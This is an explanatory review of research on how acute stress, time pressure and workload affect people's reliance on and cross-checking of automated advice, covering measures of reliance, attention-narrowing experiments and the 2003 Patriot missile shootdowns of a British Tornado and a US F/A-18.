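# How stress, time pressure and workload affect reliance on automated advice

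## What reliance on automated advice means and how it is measured

Automated advice is a classification, warning, estimate or recommendation that a machine gives to a person who must decide or act. A system that gives such advice is called a decision aid. For example, a navigation app may show a driver in an unfamiliar town a left turn. If the driver looks at the road sign before turning to confirm that the road leads to the right place, the driver is cross-checking, which means comparing automated advice with independent information before acting on it. Radar operators who read a computer's label on an aircraft and doctors who see a warning about a prescription are in a similar position, with far more at stake, and their employers expect them to check. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, investigate whether people still check when they are overloaded, rushed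 or frightened. The question is hard because checking takes time and attention, which are scarce in emergencies.

Reliance is how far a person's decision follows automated advice, whether the advice is right or wrong. The term does not imply blame. If two drivers turn left on an app's advice, they rely on it equally, even if only one checks the road sign first. The driver who doesn't check shows automation bias, which means using automated advice instead of looking for and weighing information oneself. Automation bias can lead to a commission error, which is acting on wrong advice, as when a driver follows the app into a street full of roadworks. It can also lead to an omission error, which is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when the app shows no warning that a bridge is shut and the driver does not notice the barrier until the last moment. In *Stuck on Suggestions*,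 a study of pathologists who worked with AI estimates, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) trace research on automation bias to aviation and note how little of it has dealt with health care.

An error does not prove automation bias. The driver in the roadworks may have read the sign carefully, and the sign may have been out of date.

### Workload, time pressure and acute stress

Workload is the total demand that a person's current tasks make on their attention and effort. Looking for a parking space while settling a quarrel on the back seat raises a driver's workload, even with no deadline. Time pressure is having, or believing one has, less time than a decision needs. A train that leaves in ten minutes creates time pressure, and so does a dashboard clock that runs fast. Acute stress is the short-lived bodily and mental response to a threat that a person may be unable to cope with, such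 as a lorry sliding towards their car.

Researchers do not agree on how to define workload. The survey *Human Mental Workload* lists at least 48 definitions of mental workload. The simplest, which *Measurement of Workload* adopts for practical purposes, divides the time a task requires by the time available. Twelve minutes of checks in a ten-minute window give a ratio of 1.2, and anything above 1 is overload. One objection is that skilled people do several things at once, so nobody can add up the time required with confidence. Another drawback for this report is that the ratio merges workload with time pressure, since it rises both when someone adds a task and when someone brings the deadline forward.

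"Stress" is just as ambiguous. *Assessment of the human response to acute mental stress* explains that the international ergonomics standard uses "mental stress" for the outside influences on a person and "mental strain" for their immediate effect. Acute stress, as used here, is closer to the standard's "strain". The distinction is somewhat useful because strain also depends on the person. *German version of subjective methods for measuring activation, mental workload, and attention* lists abilities, coping habits and earlier experience among the factors that determine how much strain a given load produces.

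Stress, time pressure and high workload usually occur together in a real emergency, but one can occur without the others, and experimenters tend to vary them one at a time. In *How much time to figure out how to get where?*, participants planned routes with more or less total time, with longer or shorter waits, and with or without messages that emphasized urgency. The urgency messages raised the stress that participants reported, but cutting the total time did not. Imposing a deadline in an experiment therefore does not necessarily make participants feel more stressed.

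Stressors also differ in their effects on reliance. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* found greater reliance under time pressure, but *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* found no sign that high time pressure made people depend more on their decision aid. Danger can reduce reliance. In *To (Dis)agree with Automation*, Onnasch put participants at a virtual height of either half a metre or 70 metres, and those at 70 metres monitored the automation more. Acute stress also tends to cause attentional narrowing, in which people concentrate on a few central cues. Findings about time pressure are therefore weak evidence about fear, and vice versa.

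### Trust as an attitude, reliance as behaviour

Asking people how much they trust a machine does not directly measure how much they rely on it. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, warn against treating trust and reliance as the same thing. They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that a machine will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Researchers usually measure it with questionnaires, and sometimes with bodily signals. Reliance is the act of following the machine, and it also depends on things other than trust. A driver with a low opinion of a navigation app, but no map or road signs, will probably follow its directions anyway.

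Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed experiments that measured both trust in automation and dependence on it. They found that people who trusted automation more did not necessarily depend on it more. In the experiments they reviewed that varied the automation's reliability, reliability affected trust more than twice as much as it affected dependence, according to Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) in *Transparent systems, opaque results*. Pharmer and colleagues found only low correlations between trust and compliance in two experiments of their own.

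The gap exists among professionals as well. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, had 17 US Army aviators run four tasks at once on a simulator, in trials of about five minutes. The aviators could hand any task to the automation themselves, or accept a prompt to do so that appeared when their performance slipped. Neither a questionnaire about general trust in technology nor a trust checklist after each trial predicted how long they kept the automation on. Workload did predict whether they accepted a prompt, with ratings averaging 20.8 when they accepted and 15.9 when they did not. The sample is small, and because the prompts went only to people who were already falling behind, the result may not hold for people who are coping well. But it suggests that an overloaded person can rely more on a decision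 aid without trusting it any more, and that a trust questionnaire would not detect the change.

The same aviators used the automation about as much when it was 70% accurate as when it was 90% accurate, perhaps because five minutes was too short for them to notice the difference. Reliance does not necessarily reflect the quality of the advice.

### When following the advice helps

More reliance is an improvement when the advice is right. Pharmer and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which participants steered a simulated ship away from a collision, with an aid that recommended the correct turn 87% of the time. Participants followed the aid 71% of the time, and when they did, they cleared the other ship by more than twice the distance they managed when they didn't. They accepted 89% of recommendations to turn right, which agreed with a navigation rule they had learned, but only 63%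 of recommendations to turn left, which broke it. Their reluctance to break the rule was reasonable, but it made them less safe.

Suppose that a choice has two options and that a person cannot tell good advice from bad. Accepting all the advice from an aid that is right 87% of the time gives 87% correct decisions. Accepting a random 71% of the advice and choosing the other option the rest of the time gives 0.71 × 0.87 + 0.29 × 0.13, or about 66%. Scepticism improves accuracy only if the person has some way to find out which advice is wrong, which is the purpose of cross-checking.

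*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Appropriate reliance is telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting accordingly.

Time limits make reliance harder to interpret because they also worsen people's unaided performance. The face-matching study cites an experiment in which people who saw the faces for 0.2 seconds were right about 60% of the time, against nearly 90% with two seconds. An aid that is right 85% of the time could help the first group a lot and the second much less. In the luggage-screening study, where the aid was 85% reliable, participants were more accurate without it, so it was sensible to limit their reliance on it. A rise in reliance under a deadline may therefore be a good adjustment to worse unaided performance, or it may be automation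 bias, and the size of the rise doesn't show which.

### The measures

An overall rate of agreement with automated advice is easy to collect but hard to interpret. Suppose the advice is right in 90 of 100 two-way choices. A person who accepts all 90 pieces of right advice and rejects all 10 wrong ones agrees with the advice 90% of the time and makes 100 correct decisions. A person who accepts 81 of the right pieces and 9 of the wrong ones also agrees 90% of the time, but makes only 82 correct decisions. The rate of agreement with wrong advice, reported alongside the rate for right advice, is more informative.

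*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports both, and combines them with two quantities from signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling signals from noise. Let H be the share of right advice that a person accepts, F the share of wrong advice that the person accepts, and z the function that turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. Then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

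c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A high d′ means the person discriminates well between right and wrong advice, and a negative c means they tend to agree. Someone who accepts 90% of right advice and 40% of wrong advice has a d′ of about 1.5 and a c of about −0.5. In a hurry, the same person might accept 97% of right advice and 64% of wrong advice. Their d′ is still about 1.5 but c has dropped to about −1.1, so they discriminate as well as before but agree more readily. Or they might accept 90% of both, which gives a d′ of zero and means they no longer distinguish right advice from wrong. Both changes increase agreement with wrong advice, but they call for different remedies.

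Rosbach and colleagues use a stricter measure. They record a person's answer without the machine, and later count how often wrong advice leads the person to abandon a correct answer. The first answer shows that the person could get the case right alone. But giving that answer requires the work that automation bias would have led the person to skip, so the method can detect people deferring to a machine but is poorly suited to detecting people who fail to look for themselves. This limitation affects much of the literature. Of the 22 studies of appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 took people through the decision in more than one step, and only four presented the advice together with the case (some studies used both designs). Twenty of the 22 also tested novices.

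An experimenter can observe checking directly by putting the underlying data behind buttons and recording the share that a person opens before deciding, so that opening three of four screens scores 0.75. However, a person can open a screen and take nothing in. Decision time is a cruder measure of checking. A fast answer may mean that the person skipped the check or that the check was easy, and when the experimenter sets a time limit, the limit determines much of the decision time.

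For numerical estimates there is the weight of advice, the share of the distance from a person's first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If a driver expects a journey to take 20 minutes, an app shows 60, and the driver settles on 40, the weight of advice is (40 − 20) ÷ (60 − 20) = 0.5. A value of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it fully.

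*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants, covering advice from both people and algorithms. Participants moved their estimates 32% of the way toward the advice when the description of the advisor suggested poor advice, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested good advice. Moving halfway would usually be reasonable, because the average of two independent and well-meant estimates tends to be more accurate than either one. In calm conditions, then, people usually give advice too little weight, and pressure that raises the weight from 35% to 50% might help them.

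Rosbach and colleagues point out that the measure misbehaves at the edges. People sometimes move away from the advice, or past it, and the result falls outside the range from 0 to 1. Many researchers trim such values back into the range, which can hide how strongly the advice affected people. An alternative formula divides the distance moved by the sum of that distance and the distance still left to the advice. It always stays between 0 and 1 but loses the direction of the change, as the driver's journey shows:

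| Final estimate (first 20, advice 60) | Weight of advice | Alternative formula |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 60 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | −0.25 | 0.17 |
| 70 | 1.25 | 0.83 |

The alternative formula can give a driver who reacts against the app and lowers their estimate to 10 minutes the same score as someone who followed the advice slightly. The weight of advice is undefined when the first estimate already equals the advice, because calculating it would require dividing by zero, so people who agreed with the machine from the start get no score.

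### Attention as the common cause

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) offers the most influential explanation of why people fail to check automated systems. Researchers had treated complacency, which is monitoring an automated system less than one should, as a separate subject from automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments on both and concluded that the two overlap and that both depend on how people allocate attention. Complacency appears when someone has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. For example, a driver watches for cyclists and leaves the route to the phone. In automation bias, people making a decision similarly focus on the advice and pay little attention to the evidence around it.

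They found both effects in experts as well as beginners, and automation bias in teams as well as individuals. They also concluded that simple practice does not cure complacency and that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. The claim about training is strong, given that the studies available in 2010 could hardly have covered every kind.

On this account, workload should reduce checking fairly directly, because the other tasks draw on the same attention. The prediction for danger is less clear. A threat might pull attention away from the machine, or it might fix attention on the machine if that is what protects the person from a 70-metre drop.

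### Questions for every case

The same questions apply to an experiment with students and to a missile crew at war:

- What advice did the machine give?
- Was it right?
- What independent evidence was within reach?
- How long did the people have?
- What did they check?

A driver who follows a navigation arrow into roadworks makes a commission error, but it is not automation bias if the road has no signs to compare the arrow with or the driver has only half a second to choose. What people checked is usually the hardest thing to establish. A laboratory computer logs every screen a participant opens, while an accident investigator has to rely on recordings, system logs and survivors' memories.

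## Experiments on attention under acute stress

*The Effect of Emotion on Cue Utilization and the Organization of Behavior* (Easterbrook, 1959) gives the best-known account of how stress affects attention. Some earlier experiments had found that emotion helped performance, and others had found that it harmed performance. Easterbrook proposed that both results occur because people use fewer cues as their arousal rises. A cue is any piece of information that could guide what a person does. Arousal is the general activation of the nervous system, which ranges from sleep to high alert.

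People drop cues in a particular order. Easterbrook called a cue central if it is immediately relevant to the task and peripheral if it is only occasionally or partly relevant, and the peripheral cues go first. Suppose a driver nearing a junction takes in twelve cues. Eight of them matter for getting across safely, and the other four are things like a billboard and the radio. The numbers are invented, but they show how the same process can first help the driver and then do harm:

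| Cues in use as arousal rises | Distractions among them | Useful cues among them | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 4 | 8 | Fully informed but distracted |
| 8 | 0 | 8 | Best performance |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | Half the needed information is missing |

The point at which stress starts to harm performance depends on the task. The driver in the last row would still do well on an empty road, where driving requires only four cues. A fright that improves performance on a simple task can therefore impair it on a complicated one.

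### Divers, ice water and electric shocks

Weltman, Smith and Egstrom (1971) used a pressure chamber to lead one group of people to believe that they were undergoing the equivalent of a 60-foot dive. A second group had no such belief, and the pressure never changed for either group. Everyone worked on a central visual task while watching for lights at the edge of their view. The two groups did equally well on the central task, but the people who thought they were diving detected fewer of the lights.

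Because there was no real pressure, the physical effects of a dive cannot explain the difference. A supervisor who looked only at scores on the central task would have seen nothing wrong.

Staal's literature review for NASA, *Stress, Cognition, and Human Performance* (2004), describes many experiments in which stress narrowed attention. Kohn had people read stories and comic strips under threat of electric shock, and they remembered the main features better than the details. Callaway and Dembo found that people with a foot in ice water judged objects to be larger than unstressed people did. Judging size requires attention to surrounding cues, such as shadows and neighbouring objects, so the researchers concluded that the cold had made people neglect these cues. Baddeley, who studied divers at work, found that danger narrowed attention less in experienced divers, apparently because they were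 less anxious. This is a reason for caution in applying results from students to professional crews.

Staal concludes that the evidence for narrowing is relatively clear, but also criticizes its quality. Few of the experiments checked whether the supposed stressor caused stress. Most also failed to separate the direct effect of a stressor from the effect of the feelings it causes. In a combat simulation by Entin and Serfaty, for instance, military personnel under time pressure sought less information and were worse at telling friendly submarines from hostile ones. Stress may have narrowed their attention, or they may not have had time to seek more information.

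Keinan (1987) avoided that problem by setting no time limit. In the experiment, 101 undergraduates solved multiple-choice analogies (such as "glove is to hand as sock is to what?") on a computer that tracked how they went through the possible answers. Some worked under a controllable threat of electric shock, some under an uncontrollable one, and some under no threat. The threatened students more often answered before considering all the options, and they went through the options less systematically. Whether they could control the threat made no difference. How students scanned the options also correlated with how many problems they got right.

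These students cut their search short even though they were under no time pressure. Their behaviour does not quite fit Easterbrook's hypothesis, because someone whose attention has only narrowed should still search in an orderly way among fewer things. Staal groups Keinan's result with research on hypervigilance, a state in which a threatened person's attention becomes disorganized. A person checking under stress may therefore never look at the contrary evidence, or may glance at it without working out what it means.

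### Decision quality after a stressful speech

In *Acute stress impairs decision-making at varying levels of decision complexity*, Doroc, Yadav and Murawski (2025) tested 42 people, mostly university students, on two days, measuring the quality of their decisions and tracking their eyes. On one day the participants prepared and gave a speech to persuade a hiring panel to give them their dream job, then counted down from 2047 in steps of 17, while two supposed experts watched. On the other day they talked about their hobbies and counted up in steps of 15, with nobody watching. After each session they solved 72 puzzles.

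Each puzzle showed eight items, every one with a weight and a value, along with a weight limit and a target value. Participants had up to 40 seconds to decide whether some combination of the items would reach the target without breaking the limit. Since every puzzle has a correct answer, a wrong response cannot be a matter of taste, as it might be in an experiment on risky bets. The researchers graded the difficulty with a formula:

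hardness measure = |target value − best attainable value| ÷ total value of all items

A puzzle is hard when the gap is small relative to the items' total value, because the target is then close to the border between possible and impossible. For eight items worth $200 in total, the gap would be about $6 in a hard puzzle and about $20 in an easy one. Participants solved 89.7% of the easy puzzles and 69.4% of the hard ones.

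The main analysis covered the 27 people whose cortisol, a hormone released under stress, clearly rose after the speech. Accuracy fell slightly, by 1.7 percentage points for each additional standard deviation of cortisol. The researchers had expected a larger loss on hard puzzles, but among these 27 people it was about the same on both kinds. When they analysed nearly the whole sample, the loss appeared only on the hard puzzles, so it remains unclear whether difficulty matters.

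The loss was much larger on the 36% of puzzles where people ran out of time. On those, each standard deviation increase in cortisol was associated with a drop of 4.5 points, compared with a statistically insignificant 0.7 points on the rest. Stressed people who ran out of time also tended to answer "no", as if not finding a combination meant that none existed. When the right answer was "yes", their accuracy was close to chance and 25 points lower than on puzzles they finished in time. The researchers noticed this pattern after the fact and did not assign people to run out of time, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. If it holds up, fear and a deadline together do more harm than either alone would suggest.

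The eye-tracking results count against simple narrowing. On the puzzles where time ran out, stressed participants looked at slightly more items and seemed to spend less time on each look. Doroc and colleagues rightly call this evidence tentative, because only the effect on the number of items remained in their fuller statistical models, and the eye-tracking results were sensitive to which session came first. Still, scattered, shallow looking is close to what Keinan saw. The puzzle is also poorly suited to detecting narrowing, since all eight items matter and none is plainly peripheral.

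Stress can improve performance on tasks where the surplus information is a distraction, as Easterbrook's hypothesis predicts. *Selective attention improves under stress* (Chajut and Algom, 2003) used the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word while trying to ignore the word itself, which may name a different colour. Stressed participants were better at ignoring the word. In *Can certain types of decision making be enhanced by stress?*, police officers decided in a computer simulation whether to shoot armed and unarmed men. The central cue was whether the man held a gun, and officers with larger rises in cortisol made fewer errors.

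Another possible explanation for the Stroop result is that stressed people settle for an answer sooner, which gives the distracting word less time to interfere. Duehnen, Vogel and colleagues (2024), in *Flexible processing of distractor stimuli under stress*, used a task that separates the distraction from the target in time. Participants saw two letters in quick succession and pressed a key for the second. They were told to ignore the first, although in some blocks it matched the second 75% of the time and so gave a useful hint. In two experiments, a stressful speech and arithmetic test made no significant difference to how far people's responses depended on the hint. Recordings of brain activity did show that in stressed people the first letter did less to prepare the hand to respond, a faint sign that they were dropping a useful cue.

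### Why narrowing should harm cross-checking

None of these experiments gave people advice from a machine and measured whether they checked it. Any conclusion about cross-checking drawn from them is therefore an inference, though a fairly natural one.

A decision aid normally presents its advice prominently and in direct answer to the question the person has to settle. The evidence against the advice may be on another screen, in a raw reading that needs interpretation, or known only to a busy colleague. This evidence also fits Easterbrook's description of a peripheral cue almost exactly, because it is only occasionally relevant. If an aid is right 87% of the time, like the one in the ship-steering experiment described earlier, an independent check can correct the decision in at most 13 cases out of 100 and can only confirm the advice in the rest. A person who drops the least useful cues first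 would drop the check early, usually without making an error as a result.

Warnings probably make the problem worse. Staal concludes that people under stress attend to whatever seems most important or most salient, and that signs of threat are especially salient. In one set of experiments Staal reviews, people found a picture of a snake or spider among flowers and mushrooms faster than they found a flower or mushroom among snakes and spiders. A label that marks an aircraft as hostile is both advice and a sign of threat, so it could hold attention for both reasons. People may find it easier to ignore advice that all is well, because it doesn't signal a threat.

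If this is right, stress should reduce people's ability to tell good advice from bad (the d′ of the previous section), because they no longer see the evidence that distinguishes the two. Urging a frightened operator to be more sceptical would then make them reject more good advice along with the bad. But showing the raw reading beside the advice might restore the missing cue.

People under acute stress could also fail to cross-check automated advice even if they looked in the right place. *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions* (2016), which pooled the results of earlier experiments, found that acute stress impaired working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, and cognitive flexibility, the ability to switch between tasks or ways of thinking. Cross-checking requires both, because an operator has to remember what the machine advised, turn to a different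 display, interpret that display on its own terms and compare it with the advice.

The closest older evidence concerns head-up displays, which project symbols showing flight information onto a transparent screen in front of the pilot. Staal reports findings that pilots under the workload of flying can fixate on these symbols and neglect other sources of information. The symbols are not necessarily advice, and the pilots were busy rather than afraid, but the findings show that people can attend too closely to a prominent display. A later design with symbols suited to the situation improved pilots' awareness of what was happening around them, possibly by reducing this fixation.

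### What counts as central

The inference assumes that the advice is central and the check peripheral, but which one is central depends on what the person is trying to do, not on where it appears in the visual field. *Cognitive tunneling* (1983) treats the "tunnel vision" of stressed people as a narrowing of attention rather than of eyesight. Thomas and Wulff, in *What the Acute Stress Response Suggests about Memory*, likewise describe people under acute stress as processing high-priority features more, at the expense of extraneous ones. The machine's label is the high-priority feature for an operator trying to clear a queue of alerts, but for one trying to catch the machine's mistakes it is the raw reading, and stress might then make checking better. This could be why danger made the participants in Onnasch's virtual-height experiment monitor the automation more closely.

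This flexibility is also a weakness in the theory. If researchers decide which cues were central only after seeing which ones people used, no result can contradict the theory. To test it fairly, they have to set the priorities beforehand, as Weltman and colleagues did by giving people a main task and a secondary one.

Whether arousal causes people to focus their attention is also disputed. *Myths of trauma memory* describes "attention magnets", such as horrific violence, which both draw attention and cause the emotion. In that case, the arousal is not what causes the focus. For a decision aid, this would mean that even a calm operator might fixate on a sufficiently alarming display, so keeping people calm would not be enough to prevent it.

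### Is arousal one thing?

Easterbrook's hypothesis treats arousal as a single quantity that goes up and down. Much of its intuitive appeal comes from an upside-down U-shaped curve, on which performance is best at moderate arousal. Textbooks trace the curve to experiments in 1908, in which Yerkes and Dodson used electric shocks of different strengths to teach mice to avoid a black passage. Staal points out that Yerkes and Dodson never measured how aroused or stressed the mice were, and that repeated attempts to reproduce the results in other animals failed.

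Different stressors also affect performance differently. Broadbent, whose work Staal summarizes, found that sleep loss slowed people down without making them less accurate, usually towards the end of a task. Noise made them less accurate without slowing them, also towards the end. Heat had the same effect as noise, but generally at the start. Changes in arousal alone are unlikely to explain all three patterns.

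The experiment by Doroc and colleagues has the same difficulty on a smaller scale. The rise in participants' cortisol correlated only weakly with how stressed they said they felt, and not significantly with their negative emotions, pupil size or skin sweat response. Researchers using a different measure of stress would have sorted the same people differently. Orehek (2009), in *The Role of Epistemic Motivation in the Link Between Arousal and Focus*, went further and concluded from eight studies that the link between arousal and narrow attention "needs to be seriously qualified".

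Some experiments find the opposite of narrowing. *Acute stress is associated with increased auditory distraction* describes a state of heightened vigilance in which stressed people detect threats more readily but are also more sensitive to irrelevant sights and sounds. In *Impact of acute psychosocial stress on attentional control in humans*, only the stressed group became less accurate at picking out targets, and the researchers suspect that these people had turned some of their attention to watching for further criticism. An operator in that state might notice the contradictory reading, or a string of alarms might interrupt every attempt to follow it up.

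### How mild the laboratory is

Duehnen and colleagues call the speech and arithmetic test the gold standard for inducing *mild* stress. In both their experiments and that of Doroc and colleagues, the test ended before the main task began, so participants made their decisions after the threat had passed. By contrast, Weltman's supposed divers and Keinan's students faced a threat while they worked.

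Laboratories cannot ethically impose much more stress than this, but military training offers a few harsher cases. *Stress-induced HPA activation in virtual navigation and spatial attention performance* describes two studies of mock prisoner-of-war camps, in which military personnel did worse at a test that involves copying a complicated figure and redrawing it from memory. In one of the studies, of special forces candidates, those with higher cortisol also did worse. An experiment that used public speaking as the stressor found no effect on the same test. Laboratory results may therefore understate how much stress impairs people who fear for their lives. The comparison is rough, though, because captivity training usually also involves hunger and lost sleep, either of which could impair memory on its own.

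## The Patriot missile shootdowns of friendly aircraft, 2003

The Patriot is a US Army air-defence system that tracks objects by radar, classifies them and guides missiles to intercept the hostile ones. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot crews shot down a British Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three aircrew. Both times the system had wrongly reported an incoming missile. Unlike the participants in the stress experiments, the crews were given automated advice, and they had very little time to check it.

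The Patriot crews' main job was to stop ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that the crews engaged all nine that threatened the areas they defended, and that none did any damage. The crews could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's transmissions.

### Automatic and semi-automatic modes

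In semi-automatic mode, the Patriot system identifies and ranks threats but fires only if an operator authorizes it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, so an operator who does nothing permits a launch.

Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a US system built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. An engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, Hawley had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and helped lead the Army's study of human performance after the shootdowns. Automatic control made sense for Safeguard, but Patriot operates in lower, more crowded airspace, where it is easier to mistake one object for another. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode.

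In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to manage each step of an interception. The Army was very confident in the result. By 2002, official guidance had made automatic mode the default, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a study from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

### The Tornado

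At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March, a Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq was descending towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when their radar display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The battery sent the track an encrypted identification query, which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically. When no reply came, the crew fired.

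The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) says the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, says they had less than ten seconds. The figures may be measured from different moments. The Ministry's probably deserves more weight, since it comes from the board that investigated the accident, while Hawley mentions the time only in passing.

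Either a person or the system itself did make an identification check before the launch, but the check was not independent of the advice, because the Patriot computer already used the lack of a reply as one factor in classifying a track as a missile. Neither missiles nor aircraft with broken transponders answer identification queries, so the crew could not tell from the silence which of the two they were facing.

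Better evidence existed, but the crew could not get most of it. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery did not have the codes loaded. Battalion headquarters had a wider picture of the airspace, but the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The crew could also have waited to fire, and the Ministry concluded that the system would then probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

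### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders had the batteries keep their launchers on standby. The software could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. According to Hawley, the commanders wanted a second look before any launch.

On 2 April two F/A-18s were flying back to their aircraft carrier from near Karbala. A Patriot battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile to the command centre, which also marked the track as a missile. Seconds later another battery, nearer the front, reported a missile and concluded that it was being targeted. According to the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), US Central Command found that these reports made the operators at all three sites "increasingly confident" that the threat was real.

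The officer directing the battle at the command centre then gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer meant only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first launcher to become ready fired. The officer either did not know this would happen or forgot it under the pressure of the moment. NBC News, in *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, quotes Central Command's finding that the staff also broke procedures for bringing a launcher to launch status.

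Central Command did not explain how the operators mistook an aircraft for a missile. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. *Machine Failing* (2024), an article on software in military accidents, describes how pulses from Patriot radars close to each other could create the track of a nonexistent ballistic missile when the radars followed the same aircraft. Hawley believes that the interceptor, which searches for its target with its own seeker at the end of its flight, looked for this missile and found the F/A-18.

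If that is right, the agreement between the batteries was much weaker evidence than it seemed. The operators had cross-checked the advice in a sense, but against a source that could share its error. Suppose each of two radars wrongly reports a missile on one track in 100. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong about the same track only once in 10,000 tracks. If a single fault produces both reports, the second adds no evidence.

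### What a veto is worth

A person with a veto over a fast weapon can use it well only after learning something that the machine has got wrong. Doubt on its own is rarely enough, because holding fire also has a price. Let p be the chance that a track is a real missile, G the number of people on the ground whom it would kill, and A the number in the aircraft if it is not a missile. Firing then saves more lives on average whenever

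p > A ÷ (A + G)

Suppose that shooting down a friendly aircraft would kill the two people aboard, and that failing to stop a missile would kill ten people on the ground (the ten is invented). Shooting would then minimize expected deaths if the probability that the target is a missile were above 2 ÷ 12, or about 17%. A crew who thought the Patriot's missile label had only a 50% chance of being right would still have reason to shoot.

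The formula assumes that the crew must fire immediately or not at all, which was probably false in the Tornado's case. The crew had a minute, so they could have watched the track for part of it and still had time to fire, though the Ministry did not publish how late an interception could safely begin. Waiting until that point would have added little risk and might have shown what the track was, but the Army had taught its crews to engage early.

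Operators can also abort a Patriot missile in flight. Hawley reports that an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer at the command centre for not doing so, because it judged that the evidence available after the launch was sufficient. Central Command said that no disciplinary action was warranted. The pilot's father told reporters that the missiles hit less than ten seconds after the pilot saw them launch. In that time, an officer who had not meant to fire would have had to realize that a launch was happening and then reject a conclusion that three groups of people shared. Hawley calls the board's finding hindsight bias, which seems fair.

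US policy requires "positive human control" of such weapons. Hawley complains that nobody has clearly defined the phrase and that in practice it can mean little more than "having a warm body at the system's control station". Semi-automatic mode does not necessarily solve this. CSET notes that in some of the 2003 incidents the system was in that mode and a person confirmed the engagement of a wrongly identified track.

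### Causes other than the shortage of time

The Ministry did not list shortage of time among its eight contributory factors in the loss of the Tornado, but it mentioned the one-minute limit when it criticised how the crew had learned to respond.

One factor was the classification rules, which were written broadly to cover anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. An aircraft descending to land could match them. The board thought the rules should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. Another factor was the Tornado's transponder. Ground crew had tested it before engine start, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit.

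Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* argues that automation and its speed were probably sufficient to cause the Tornado's loss, though other systems might have prevented it. "Sufficient" seems too strong, because the Ministry found that a reply from the transponder would have prevented both the classification and the launch.

The Defense Science Board found the same weaknesses across the whole force. The encrypted identification system performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. The board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Links between air-defence units were so limited that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone".

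Training made this worse. The Ministry writes that the Army trained Patriot crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". Their exercises covered generic threats and gave little practice in recognizing false alarms. Hawley adds that Army investigators criticized "rote drills", and that the Army tended to put inexperienced people in key crew positions. A crew that fires promptly on the machine's label may therefore be doing what it practised rather than losing its judgement under pressure. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), from the US military's media service, DVIDS, reports Central Command's conclusion that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement.

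*Machine Failing* traces the main cause back further still, to how the Pentagon bought software. Contractors settled the design first and tested it with real operators only when it was too late to make fundamental changes. Operators and pilots knew about the identification problems before the war, which is the strongest support for this view. Pilots disliked flying near Patriot batteries because the radars so often locked on to them.

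Trust in the system was also poorly suited to the airspace over Iraq. Two of the 11 engagements by US Patriot crews, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft, because there were only nine enemy missiles to engage. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the first 30 days, so the rate per sortie was only about one in 20,000. General trust in the system also obscured differences in how reliable its labels were. Crews fired ten times at what the system called a ballistic missile, and the label was right nine times. The only time they fired at what it called an anti-radiation missile, they hit the Tornado.

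Both shootdowns were commission errors. Hawley also attributes them to automation bias. That is plausible, particularly because the force had learned to trust the machine, but it is harder to establish when crews had so little independent evidence available. The Patriot crews still needed to rely less on their system, whether or not automation bias was the cause.

### What remains unknown

Nobody can test whether the same crew would have decided differently if it had had ten minutes. The Ministry's finding about delay is the closest evidence, but it concerns what the computer would have done. More time might have saved the Tornado only because the computer would have changed the label on the screen, even if the crew had checked nothing.

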